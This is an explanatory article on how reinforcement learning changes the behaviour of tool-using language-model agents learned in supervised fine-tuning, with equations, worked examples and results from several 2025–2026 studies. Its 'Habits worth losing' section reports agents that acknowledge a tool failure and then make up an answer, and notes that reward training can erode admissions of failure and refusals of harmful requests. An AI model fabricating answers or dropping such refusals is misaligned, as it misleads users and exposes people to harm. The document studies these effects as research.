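# Keeping tool-using agents close to their supervised behaviour during reinforcement learning

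## What does it mean for an agent to drift from its supervised behaviour?

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to outside programs such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and separate software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before continuing. Developers usually teach tool use in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example sessions of good tool use. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

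Behavioural drift is a change, during reinforcement learning, in behaviour the agent learned during the supervised stage. The example sessions in that stage teach the agent how to operate a tool, but also when to call one and when to answer directly, when to refuse, when to admit not knowing, and how to lay out a response. In reinforcement learning, the score often depends only on whether the final answer was correct.

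### One agent, two stages

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, trained an agent of this kind in both stages. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters that reads images and text, and gave it two tools: Zoom, which crops and enlarges part of an image, and Code, which runs Python that the model writes. The supervised stage was one pass through 2,000 example sessions. The reinforcement-learning stage was 32 updates, with reward only for a correct final answer.

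Researchers call one complete attempt at a task a rollout, or trajectory. Here is an invented rollout for such an agent, with a sales chart as the image.

| Part of the rollout | Content | Who or what produces it | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | By what percentage did sales rise from 2019 to 2021? | Dataset | No |
| Reasoning | The bars read 48 and 66. I need the relative change, so I will compute it. | Model | Yes |
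| Tool call | Code: print((66 - 48) / 48 * 100) | Model | Yes |
| Tool output | 37.5 | Python interpreter | No |
| Final reasoning and answer | Sales rose by 37.5 percent. | Model | Yes |

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last column of the table records a rule called masking, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes as standard practice. Under this rule, the training loss skips the question and the tool output, so the model does not learn to predict what the interpreter will print. The same rule applies in reinforcement learning. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a search engine and updated them only on the tokens the model wrote, excluding those from retrieved passages. Masked text still affects what the model writes, because the model reads it before choosing its next words.

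### What each stage optimises

Write $x$ for a task, $y$ for a rollout and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, meaning the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to its next token. With $m_t$ equal to 1 for the tokens in the "Yes" rows and 0 elsewhere, the supervised loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $D$ is the set of example sessions. Suppose an example calls Code at some point and the policy gives that call a probability of 0.5. The call then adds 0.69 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9 it would add only 0.11. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the probability of what the examples contain, tool calls included, whether or not a given call helped to reach the answer.

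Many developers treat supervised training as a warm-up for reinforcement learning. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), on agents that use chemistry tools, reports that a base model was slow to learn the tool-calling format through reinforcement learning alone. Training on worked sessions taught the model the format and gave it a rough idea of which tool to choose. In those experiments, this warm-up helped at least as much as the reinforcement learning.

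The reinforcement-learning objective is the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents both objectives in this notation. The difference that matters here is the source of $y$, which comes from the examples in the supervised loss and from the policy itself in the expected reward. The examples therefore influence the second stage only through its starting weights, unless the developer adds a term to the objective, most commonly a penalty on distance from the starting model.

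Much of the work on tool use turns the reward into an update by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The algorithm samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same task and gives each an advantage, a score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

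Suppose two of eight rollouts of the chart question are correct (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.25. The variance is $(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8 = 0.1875$, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The update then raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the two successes and lowers the probability of those it wrote in the six failures. When successes are rarer, each one gets a larger push.

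The calculation divides by $n$ inside the standard deviation, as *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) does; software that divides by $n-1$ would give +1.62 and −0.54. If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question on that step. The formula contains no term for conduct, so with a correctness-only reward, a rollout that called Code and a rollout that guessed receive the same advantage if both reached the right answer.

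### Measuring distance between two policies

The usual measure of how far training has moved a model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options,

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It equals zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, but it is not symmetric, so the order of $P$ and $Q$ matters.

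Reduce the agent to one choice, calling a tool or answering directly. Let the reference policy, a frozen copy of the supervised checkpoint, call a tool half the time, and let the current policy call one 5 percent of the time. With the current policy first,

$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.5} + 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.5} = -0.115 + 0.610 = 0.49$$

and with the reference policy first,

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.05} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.95} = 1.151 - 0.321 = 0.83.$$

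KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Reinforcement learning normally puts the current policy first, a direction that Lambert calls the reverse KL to the reference policy. This direction is convenient because the trainer can estimate it by averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities over rollouts that the current policy has already produced.

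Reverse KL heavily penalises a policy for taking up something the reference almost never did, but penalises it much less for giving something up. If the current policy stopped calling tools altogether, the reverse KL on this choice would rise only to $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the KL in the other direction would be infinite. Supervised training has the opposite tendency. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) explains that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising a KL divergence with the demonstrated behaviour first, which penalises the model for leaving out any demonstrated behaviour. The two stages therefore differ in how they measure departures as well as in their targets.

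### Distance, conduct and skill

Researchers apply the word "drift", or near-synonyms such as "shift" and "forgetting", to three quantities:

- distance between output distributions, which the KL divergence measures;
- change in observable conduct, such as the tool initiation rate (the share of rollouts with at least one tool call), the refusal rate or adherence to a format;
- loss of skills, meaning lower accuracy on tasks that the model used to do well.

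A study that reports one of these has not reported the others. The KL divergence between two policies over a whole rollout is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so its size need not match the size of the change in behaviour. If only the opening decision in the example above changes, the total is 0.49 nats. Averaged over a 600-token rollout, that is 0.0008 nats per token, which would be hard to tell from zero on a training chart, although tool use has fallen by nine-tenths. Conversely, a policy that only rephrases its reasoning, diverging by 0.02 nats per token, accumulates 12 nats over the same length without changing a single tool decision.

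Hu and colleagues ran an experiment on conduct and task score. They built three supervised datasets of equal size from the same pool. The tool-using examples contained one call each in the first dataset, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. They trained one model on each dataset, then gave all three models the same reinforcement learning, with the same questions in the same order. They tested each model before and after reinforcement learning on 6,431 questions from five visual benchmarks, once with the tools available and once without. All figures below are percentages, given before and after reinforcement learning.

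| Calls per tool-using example | Tool initiation rate | Accuracy, tools available | Accuracy, tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7 → 75.0 | 59.3 → 67.7 | 59.7 → 67.7 |
| Two or three | 58.5 → 20.8 | 47.4 → 67.7 | 62.1 → 70.6 |
| Four or more | 50.6 → 5.4 | 43.5 → 66.2 | 63.5 → 68.9 |

These models have nearly the same final accuracy with tools, but one calls a tool on three questions in four and another on about one in nineteen. Measures of behaviour can also disagree with each other. In the model trained on the longest sessions, the few rollouts that still used tools averaged slightly more calls after reinforcement learning (6.3, up from 5.6), so a developer who tracked only calls per tool-using rollout would have missed the collapse in tool use. These are single runs of one small model, so they show that tool use can collapse while final accuracy still looks good, but not how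 common this is.

A second case is refusing to call a tool when none is suitable. Qian and colleagues tested models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that includes questions of this kind. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters handled 82.5 percent of them correctly before any training. Supervised training on 400 examples lowered this to 60.1 percent. Reinforcement learning with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, lowered it further to 48.4 percent, even as overall accuracy on the benchmark rose from 40.2 to just under 43 percent. Refusal accuracy was 58.6 percent when GRPO was used instead of PPO. Part of the decline therefore came from supervised training, which is a reason to be careful about treating the supervised checkpoint as the standard for good behaviour.

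In two studies, reinforcement learning preserved skills outside the training target better than supervised training did. Chen and colleagues define forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on tasks outside the training target. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy on the puzzle rose by 60.4 points and average accuracy on the other tasks rose by half a point. Supervised training on answers from a larger model raised puzzle accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered average accuracy on the other tasks by 36.4 points. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same contrast with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on several tasks, including tool use. Reinforcement learning left the model's scores on general benchmarks nearly unchanged.

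An agent can keep every skill on a benchmark list and still behave quite differently, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning preserves behaviour. Both studies started with general instruction-following models and tested whether broad abilities survived, not whether an agent fresh from supervised tool training kept its habits. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the agent that nearly stopped calling tools also became better at answering without them.

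Researchers disagree about how well distance from the original model predicts loss of skill. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting closely. A fitted curve accounted for 96 percent of the variation in a small image-classification network and 71 percent in language models. Chen and colleagues report that the relation did not always hold in their experiments. Divergence figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, because Shenfeld and colleagues define the divergence with the original model first, the opposite order from the usual training penalty.

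### Which behaviour should survive

A model that did not drift at all would have learned nothing from the second stage. Qian and colleagues left out the KL penalty so that the model could adapt more freely to their response format and reward, and they report faster convergence with comparable performance. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model with supervised tool training averaged fewer than one working tool call per rollout on Countdown. Reinforcement learning raised that to about one, and accuracy also improved. This change counts as drift by any of the measures above, but it is desirable.

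Persistent behaviour is not always worth keeping. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained only for answer accuracy with models that were first rewarded directly for tool use. The accuracy-only models stayed near one call per sample, while the others kept making three to five, even though the later reward contained no bonus for calling tools. This suggests that a habit can outlast the reward that created it. But when the early stage rewarded any call, useful or not, the models called tools very often and many of their actions were redundant. A training method that preserved that habit would be preserving a fault.

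Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on the longest sessions in Hu and colleagues' experiment scored 20 points worse with tools than without. During reinforcement learning, it stopped making most of its tool calls. That was an improvement for a developer who cares only about correct answers, but a loss for one who wanted the calls for another reason, such as letting a person check the calculation afterwards. The loss would not have shown up in the accuracy figures.

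Developers must decide which supervised behaviours should survive reinforcement learning, and they can rely on the reward for only part of this decision. There is a fair case for letting reinforcement learning revise a habit if it affects whether the answer is right and the training tasks exercise it. But the reward often doesn't measure behaviours such as leaving an unsuitable tool alone, refusing a harmful request or admitting ignorance. A developer who wants to keep these has to name them before training and measure them separately during it.

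The countermeasures differ in where they act. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, whatever the behaviour. Gated rewards give credit for good conduct only when a condition is met, usually that the answer is correct. *MATCH* (2026), which uses gates itself, also describes tool-learning rewards that split correctness into finer parts and methods that adjust the advantage instead of the reward. Group-relative penalties set the penalty for a behaviour by comparing the rollout with others for the same task. Mixed-data objectives bring the supervised examples back into the loss, and Jiang and colleagues catalogue many variants, from weighted sums of the supervised and reinforcement losses to schedules that alternate between them. In on-policy distillation, the model trains on its own rollouts to match a teacher model's token probabilities. Lambert describes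 its growing use in 2026 as a final stage that merges several specialist models into one, after each has had its own supervised and reinforcement training.

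## Why does reinforcement learning change behaviour that the reward never mentions?

An outcome reward assigns one score to a whole rollout, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token the model wrote. A correct answer therefore reinforces everything that came before it, including the layout of the reasoning and the decision to call a tool. Even if the reward contains no term for a habit, the habit becomes more likely if it appears more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones, and less likely if the reverse is true.

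Suppose that four of eight rollouts on the chart question call Code and four answer directly, and that one of the Code rollouts and three of the direct ones are correct. Half the rollouts succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Of the Code rollouts, one therefore raises the probability of calling Code and three lower it. Of the direct rollouts, three raise the probability of answering directly and one lowers it. The same weights govern this decision on other questions, so the agent may also stop calling Code where it would have helped.

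Training compares Code with direct answers, so Code can become less likely even if it usually works. This would happen if three of the four Code rollouts and all four direct answers were correct. For a habit unrelated to correctness, the updates should cancel out on average, but over a few dozen updates chance can make the habit more or less common.

### The selection equation

Hu and colleagues express this process as an equation. For a single question, let $I$ be the tool initiation rate, $C$ the accuracy of rollouts that call a tool and $D$ the accuracy of rollouts that do not. Overall accuracy is then

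$$A = IC + (1-I)D$$

They assume that training changes the probability $p$ of each rollout at a rate that depends on its reward $R$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (R - A)\,p$$

Here $t$ measures progress through training. Adding this up over all the rollouts that call a tool gives $dI/dt$ on the left. On the right, the sum of $pR$ is $IC$ and the sum of $pA$ is $IA$, so $dI/dt = I(C - A)$. Substituting the expression for $A$ gives $C - A = (1-I)(C-D)$, and therefore

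$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

The sign depends only on whether rollouts with tools succeed more often than rollouts without them. The factor $I(1-I)$ is largest when the agent calls a tool half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never does. An agent that has almost stopped calling tools therefore resumes slowly at first, even if calling them has become useful.

Suppose $I = 0.5$, $C = 0.3$ and $D = 0.6$. Then $dI/dt = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-0.3) = -0.075$, so tool use initially falls by 7.5 percentage points per unit of training time. $C$ rises because training also reduces the share of failures among tool-using rollouts. Solving the equations gives the following path, in percent.

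| Training time $t$ | Tool initiation rate $I$ | Accuracy with tools $C$ | Accuracy without tools $D$ | Overall accuracy $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| 1 | 42.7 | 53.8 | 80.3 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 37.6 | 76.0 | 91.7 | 85.8 |
| 3 | 35.1 | 89.6 | 96.8 | 94.3 |
| Limit | 33.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The decline stops at one third because both kinds of rollout eventually succeed every time, leaving no difference in success to select on. That limit equals $IC/A = 0.15/0.45$, the share of correct rollouts that used a tool at the start of training.

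The idealised derivation assumes that there is a fixed, finite set of possible rollouts, each with some initial probability, and that training can adjust these probabilities freely and continuously. It omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation and any penalty for leaving a reference policy. Hu and colleagues state that their update is not an exact restatement of GRPO. The equation also treats each question separately, whereas a real model answers every question with the same weights.

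### Why the agents trained on long sessions stopped calling tools

Of Hu and colleagues' three agents, described in the previous section, the first learned from sessions with one tool call, the second from sessions with two or three, and the third from sessions with at least four. During identical reinforcement learning, the first agent came to call tools slightly more often, the second called them much less often, and the third almost stopped calling them.

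Each supervised dataset contained 750 Zoom sessions, 750 Code sessions and the same 500 sessions without tools. The datasets were roughly equal in total length. In the second stage, each update used five rollouts for each of 512 questions.

The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of $C - D$ before reinforcement learning. If an agent's direct answers are equally accurate with and without tools available, the whole difference in its accuracy comes from the questions on which it called a tool, and dividing that difference by the tool initiation rate gives $C - D$. This is about −0.5 points for the one-call agent, −25 for the agent trained on two or three calls and −40 for the agent trained on four or more. The agents fall in the same order as their changes in tool use, although the estimate is too coarse to explain the one-call agent's rise of seven points.

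The equation predicts the size of the change less accurately. If every question behaved like the average one, it predicts that the third agent would still call a tool on about 28 percent of questions at the end, but the observed figure was 5 percent. Shared weights are one plausible reason for the gap, since learning to avoid tools on one question can reduce their use on others. The estimate is also uncertain. After reinforcement learning, having tools available still lowered this agent's score by 2.7 points, although it used them on only 5 percent of questions, so the tool instructions in the prompt may have made some of its direct answers worse.

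Hu and colleagues point to pre-call reasoning, the text a model writes before each call, to explain why tools hurt the second and third agents. It averaged 623 tokens per call in the one-call dataset, 302 in the middle one and 161 in the dataset with the longest sessions. For Code, the averages were 991, 423 and 134. With total length held roughly constant, extra calls left less room to work out what each call was for. The experiment therefore varied both the number of calls and the amount of reasoning before each one.

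The surviving tool-using rollouts changed during reinforcement learning in a way that fits this explanation. Their reasoning before the first call grew from 306 to 391 tokens in the second agent and from 266 to 385 in the third. This is only suggestive, because reasoning can grow longer during reinforcement learning for other reasons.

### Filtering the supervised examples

Hu and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the supervised data. They ranked the sessions with four or more calls by average reasoning per call and kept the top ones until they had about a quarter of the original training tokens. This left 320 of the 2,000 sessions, including 80 direct answers. They repeated the smaller set four times so the model saw about as much text as before, then ran the usual reinforcement learning. The table compares this with several controls.

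| Supervised data | Accuracy after reinforcement learning, tools available (%) |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 sessions | 66.2 |
| Quarter with the most reasoning per call | 69.8 |
| Random quarter, same mix of tools | 66.7 |
| Random quarter, also matched on source, number of calls and session length | 68.4 |
| Quarter with the most reasoning in total | 65.2 |
| Half with the most reasoning per call | 67.9 |
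| That same half, with about half of the pre-call reasoning deleted | 65.9 |

The filter added 3.5 points. The simple random selection added only 0.4, so repeating a small dataset does not explain the gain. But the matched random selection added 2.2 points without using reasoning length, so most of the gain could have come from the kinds of session the filter tended to select. That leaves 1.4 points for pre-call reasoning, and a difference of that size between single runs is not reliable. Hu and colleagues trained the full and filtered versions with three random seeds each and found an average gap of 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1 across the full-data runs. They did not repeat the random controls.

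The deletion experiment is stronger evidence because it kept the questions, tool calls and answers the same. However, equalising the amount of pre-call reasoning required four passes over the shortened sessions and two over the intact ones, so the model saw the other parts of the shortened sessions twice as often.

In a longer run of 64 updates, tool use fell sharply both with and without filtering, but only the filtered agent partly recovered. Its tool initiation rate fell from 58 percent to 3 percent by update 16, then rose to 19 percent by the end. The unfiltered agent's rate fell from 60 percent to 6 percent by update 16 and to 0.1 percent by the end. At update 16, a developer would probably have judged the filtered agent the worse of the two, but by the end it was 3.2 points more accurate than the unfiltered agent.

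Under the selection equation, this kind of recovery can't happen on a single question, because $C$ and $D$ follow the same growth law, so whichever starts higher stays higher. But an average over many questions can fall and then rise if tool use falls quickly on some and rises slowly on others. The agent may also have learned to write better calls, which the equation leaves out because it assumes a fixed set of rollouts.

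Some evidence suggests that the filtered agent makes better tool calls. After 32 updates, access to tools raised the filtered agent's accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered the unfiltered agent's by 2.7. Hu and colleagues also used another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, to grade samples of tool use. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, it graded the filtered agent's use of Code's output as correct 71 percent of the time, against 42 percent for the unfiltered agent.

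Long sessions may be good starting material in some settings. *ASTER*, another 2026 paper, reports that sessions with many tool calls gave reinforcement learning a good start. Hu and colleagues, who cite it, suggest that the results differ because of how much reasoning accompanies each call.

### How reinforcement learning can also forget less

The collapse of tool use seems to conflict with the finding in the previous section that reinforcement learning damages a model's other skills less than supervised training does. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. both attribute that advantage to on-policy data, meaning text that the model being trained has just written.

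Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on science questions. GRPO and a simpler method that reinforces only correct answers learned from the model's own output. Ordinary supervised training and a method called SimPO learned from text written in advance. SimPO also learns from wrong answers, as GRPO does, but its forgetting resembled that of supervised training. The simpler method behaved like GRPO. The model therefore forgot less when it learned from its own output, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. None of the reinforcement-learning runs included a KL penalty.

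Supervised training on the right examples can also retain old skills. In a small image-classification task with many acceptable answers, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels that required the smallest KL divergence from the original model. A network trained on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Removing the KL penalty left the balance of learning and forgetting similar in every combination of model and task except Llama models trained to follow instructions. They also tested supervised training on the model's own correct answers. Forgetting was severe when the answers were collected once, before training, but Qwen models forgot little or nothing when new answers were collected at the start of each pass through the data. Generating new text once per pass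 takes less compute than doing so at every update.

Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.52 across their runs between forgetting and the KL divergence from the original model. After supervised training on its own answers to general-knowledge questions, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. After GRPO on the Countdown puzzle, the same model had a divergence of 34.9 but lost only 0.9 points. Divergence on one training task is evidently a poor guide to forgetting after training on another. Within each task, though, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting.

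Larger models trained on agent tasks show the same advantage. *PivotRL* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes a form of reinforcement learning that starts short rollouts from intermediate points in supervised sessions. Its experiments trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on four kinds of work, including conversational tool use and software engineering. On unrelated tests, such as mathematics and science questions, scores rose by an average of 0.2 points with this method and fell by an average of 9.5 with supervised training on the same data. The method includes a KL penalty, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy data.

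Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters in five interactive environments. Training in several environments one after another caused little forgetting. But when a seven-billion-parameter model was trained only in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, its score on WebShop, an online shopping task, fell from 28.6 to 10.3 percent. In a simplified simulation, Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from anything the starting policy did.

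### Why both findings can be true

The studies of forgetting tested skills that training did not target. Hu and colleagues instead tested how an agent chose between two ways of doing the kind of task it was training on, where the reward directly affects behaviour.

The theories behind the two results are also compatible. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when the reward is only right or wrong, the always-correct policy closest to the original is the original with its wrong rollouts removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent. If the model can represent any policy, this is the same end point that the selection equation gives.

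In the worked example, 15 percent of all rollouts used a tool and were correct, and 30 percent were correct without one. Discarding the failures leaves a policy that uses tools a third of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is $-\ln 0.45$, or 0.80 nats. An always-correct policy that kept calling tools half the time would have a divergence of at least

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.15} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.30} = 0.86$$

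Reinforcement learning can make an agent answer correctly with the smallest possible change to its starting policy and still remove a third of its tool calls. Preserving the habit of calling tools would then mean moving further from the starting policy.

A theorem in *PivotRL* adds a condition under which a habit should survive. If two actions earn the same reward, whether both are accepted or both rejected, the ideal KL-penalised update preserves the ratio of their probabilities. It changes only the balance between accepted and rejected actions. A preference between two equally successful tools should therefore remain, while a preference for a less successful one should weaken. Real training follows this pattern only approximately because samples are limited and actions share weights.

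### Habits worth losing

Supervised training also teaches habits that a developer would want to remove. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's tools change after training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about places in Beijing using twelve tools for looking up details such as coordinates, telephone numbers and ticket prices. They trained one agent on example sessions and another with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers and correct format.

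They then altered the tools in several ways. In one test, they kept a familiar tool's name but changed its description to forbid the old use, and added a new tool for that job. In another, the old tool returned an error message that named its replacement. In a third, they added a single tool that could do the work of two, and in a fourth, they reversed the order in which the tools depended on one another. The table gives results at the end of training, with ranges where Lv and colleagues tested three tools separately.

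| Test | Agent trained on examples | Agent trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original tools: accuracy | 82% | 91% |
| Old tool forbidden by its description: accuracy | 41–57% | 64–74% |
| Error message names a replacement: accuracy | 49–65% | 89–90% |
| One new tool replaces two: rate of calls to the new tool | 0.5–1.1% | 4–15% |
| Order of dependencies reversed: accuracy | 40% | 44% |

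The agent trained on examples had tied its behaviour to the tools' names. It called the forbidden tool 8 to 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 to 6 percent for the other agent. The untrained model's rates were 2 to 8 percent, so training on examples had caused most of the problem. When this agent received an error message with an instruction to switch tools, it often continued as if the call had succeeded. This habit is hardly worth preserving during reinforcement learning, but a penalty that keeps the agent close to its supervised checkpoint could preserve it.

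Reinforcement learning also produced rigid habits. When the dependencies were reversed, both trained agents lost about half their accuracy and often followed the old order despite the new documentation. Lv and colleagues tested three combined tools, one at a time. On average, the untrained model called the new tool 15 percent of the time, the agent trained by reinforcement learning 8 percent, and the agent trained on examples 1 percent.

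These tests compare two training methods and do not follow one agent through both stages. The GRPO agent seems to have started from the untrained model, since its accuracy after 40 updates was only 54 percent. The results therefore suggest which supervised habits are faulty, but they don't show that reinforcement learning would remove them. Better supervised examples may fix these habits sooner. Lv and colleagues added sessions with renamed tools, unexpected errors and impossible tasks to the supervised data. For the ticket-price tool, this cut the relative loss of accuracy in the forbidden-tool test from 50 percent to 4 percent.

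The last group of tests covered cases where a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed. The right response was to say that the task was impossible, a habit most developers would want to keep. The untrained model did so in 12 percent of cases, and the agent trained on examples almost never did. The agent trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged the failure and then made up an answer anyway.

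The selection equation accounts for this if $I$ stands for the rate of admitting failure instead of the rate of calling tools. Every training question had an answer, so a rollout that admitted failure could never be correct, and $C$ was zero. Training then lowers the admission rate on every question that the model sometimes gets right. It can reduce refusals of harmful requests in a similar way, as a later section covers. Training can raise the admission rate only if the training set includes impossible tasks and the reward counts an honest admission as the correct answer to them.

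## How do tool outputs destabilise training, and what shows it early?

In the selection equation, successful behaviour gradually replaces unsuccessful behaviour, but training with tools is often less orderly. In several published experiments, reward rose for a hundred updates or more and then collapsed, and the agent began to write malformed tool calls or nonsense.

### Text the model did not write

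After the first tool call in a rollout, everything the model writes depends partly on masked text from outside, such as search results, program output and error messages, whereas in single-answer training the model writes everything after the question itself. An early mistake, such as a badly worded search, also leaves unhelpful text in the context for later turns. An agent with a 5 percent chance of an unrecoverable mistake on each turn would get through ten turns without one only about 60 percent of the time.

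*SimpleTIR* (2025) describes how training becomes unstable in models that write and run code over several turns. Interpreter output can look very different from the text a model learned from, and the tokens the model generates next tend to have unusually low probabilities. In one example, the model's first turn had high token probabilities, its second and third contained low-probability stretches, and its fourth was nonsense. Multi-turn training collapsed, with repeated spikes in the size of the gradient (the quantity that sets the direction and size of each update), while a single-turn version of the same training ran smoothly.

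Unreliable tools make learning harder too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced some tool outputs with error messages while training a three-billion-parameter model. The model coped with occasional errors, but at a 10 percent error rate it learned more slowly and performed clearly worse, even in tests where the tools always worked.

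### Importance ratios and clipping

Training software usually generates a batch of rollouts and then makes one or more updates from it. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the rollouts. The importance ratio corrects for this difference at each token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, which is usually much more recent than the reference policy in a KL penalty. GRPO and PPO then limit the ratio's influence by clipping. For a token with advantage $A$, they maximise

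$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. If $A$ is positive, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the ratio passes 1.2. If $A$ is negative, it stops rewarding further decreases once the ratio drops below 0.8.

Clipping does not limit a token's effect on the update when its advantage is negative and its probability has risen. Suppose a token in a failed rollout has an advantage of −0.58, but other updates have made it five times as likely as before. The unclipped term is −2.9 and the clipped term is −0.70. The objective uses the minimum, −2.9, so the token has its full effect.

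Extreme ratios arise most easily at improbable tokens. Adding 0.01 to a probability of 0.50 gives a ratio of 1.02, but adding 0.01 to a probability of 0.001 gives a ratio of 11. If tool outputs lead the model to write improbable tokens, they make extreme ratios more likely.

Long rollouts cause a further problem because clipping each token separately does not correct for the change in the probability of the whole rollout (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *RTPO*). If every token in a 600-token rollout had a probability ratio of 1.01, none would reach the clipping limit, but the whole rollout would be about 390 times as likely as before. This matters most when short rollouts finish first and are used to update the model while longer ones are still running. Li and colleagues also note that some systems shorten the history while generating a rollout but use the full history in training, so the two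 probabilities in the ratio are conditioned on different text.

### Extreme ratios behind normal averages

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports instability in long-running training of tool-using agents. To study it, the company ran a small experiment with an instruction-tuned open-weight model in a long tool-using loop. It tracked the 95th percentile of the absolute per-token log-ratio, separately for text-only contexts and contexts that followed a tool output.

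The 95th percentile stayed level or fell in text-only contexts but grew steadily after tool outputs. Average loss, reward and entropy showed no matching spike. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth. Microsoft presents this as a qualitative pattern rather than a set of thresholds, and says it designed the experiment for clear diagnosis, not statistical power.

Batch-wide statistics can hide the problem. Suppose a batch has 10,000 tokens, 1,000 of which follow a tool output, and 100 of those 1,000 have an absolute log-ratio of 2. Those 100 tokens add only 0.02 to the batch average, and because they are only 1 percent of the batch, the overall 95th percentile can stay normal. But they are 10 percent of the tokens that follow tool outputs, so the 95th percentile for that group is at least 2.

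Microsoft uses effective sample size as a supporting signal. A common formula for weights $w_i$ is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. For 100 rollouts of equal weight, it gives 100. If one rollout has a weight of 50 and the rest have 1, it gives about 8.5, because that rollout dominates the update. The result depends on window size and batch composition, so its trend is more useful than its value.

The finding applies less directly to GRPO because Microsoft's variance formula divides by the probability under a reference policy, while GRPO's clipped objective divides by the probability under the policy that generated the batch. If a system generates fresh rollouts for every update, GRPO's ratio should have smaller extremes.

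### Lazy Likelihood Displacement

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied collapse in agents that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Following the Search-R1 training method, they trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with three and seven billion parameters. All four models collapsed within 300 updates under ordinary GRPO. Deng and colleagues attribute this to Lazy Likelihood Displacement, in which training fails to raise the probability of correct responses, or lowers it. Incorrect responses can also become less likely, as probability shifts to other text.

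Training went through three phases. At first, the likelihood of correct responses stayed level while reward rose. Between about updates 60 and 120, likelihood fell slowly, but reward kept rising and the gradient stayed stable. After update 120, likelihood dropped sharply, the gradient surged and training collapsed. Response length and the frequency of valid searches hardly changed before the collapse, so neither would have given a warning.

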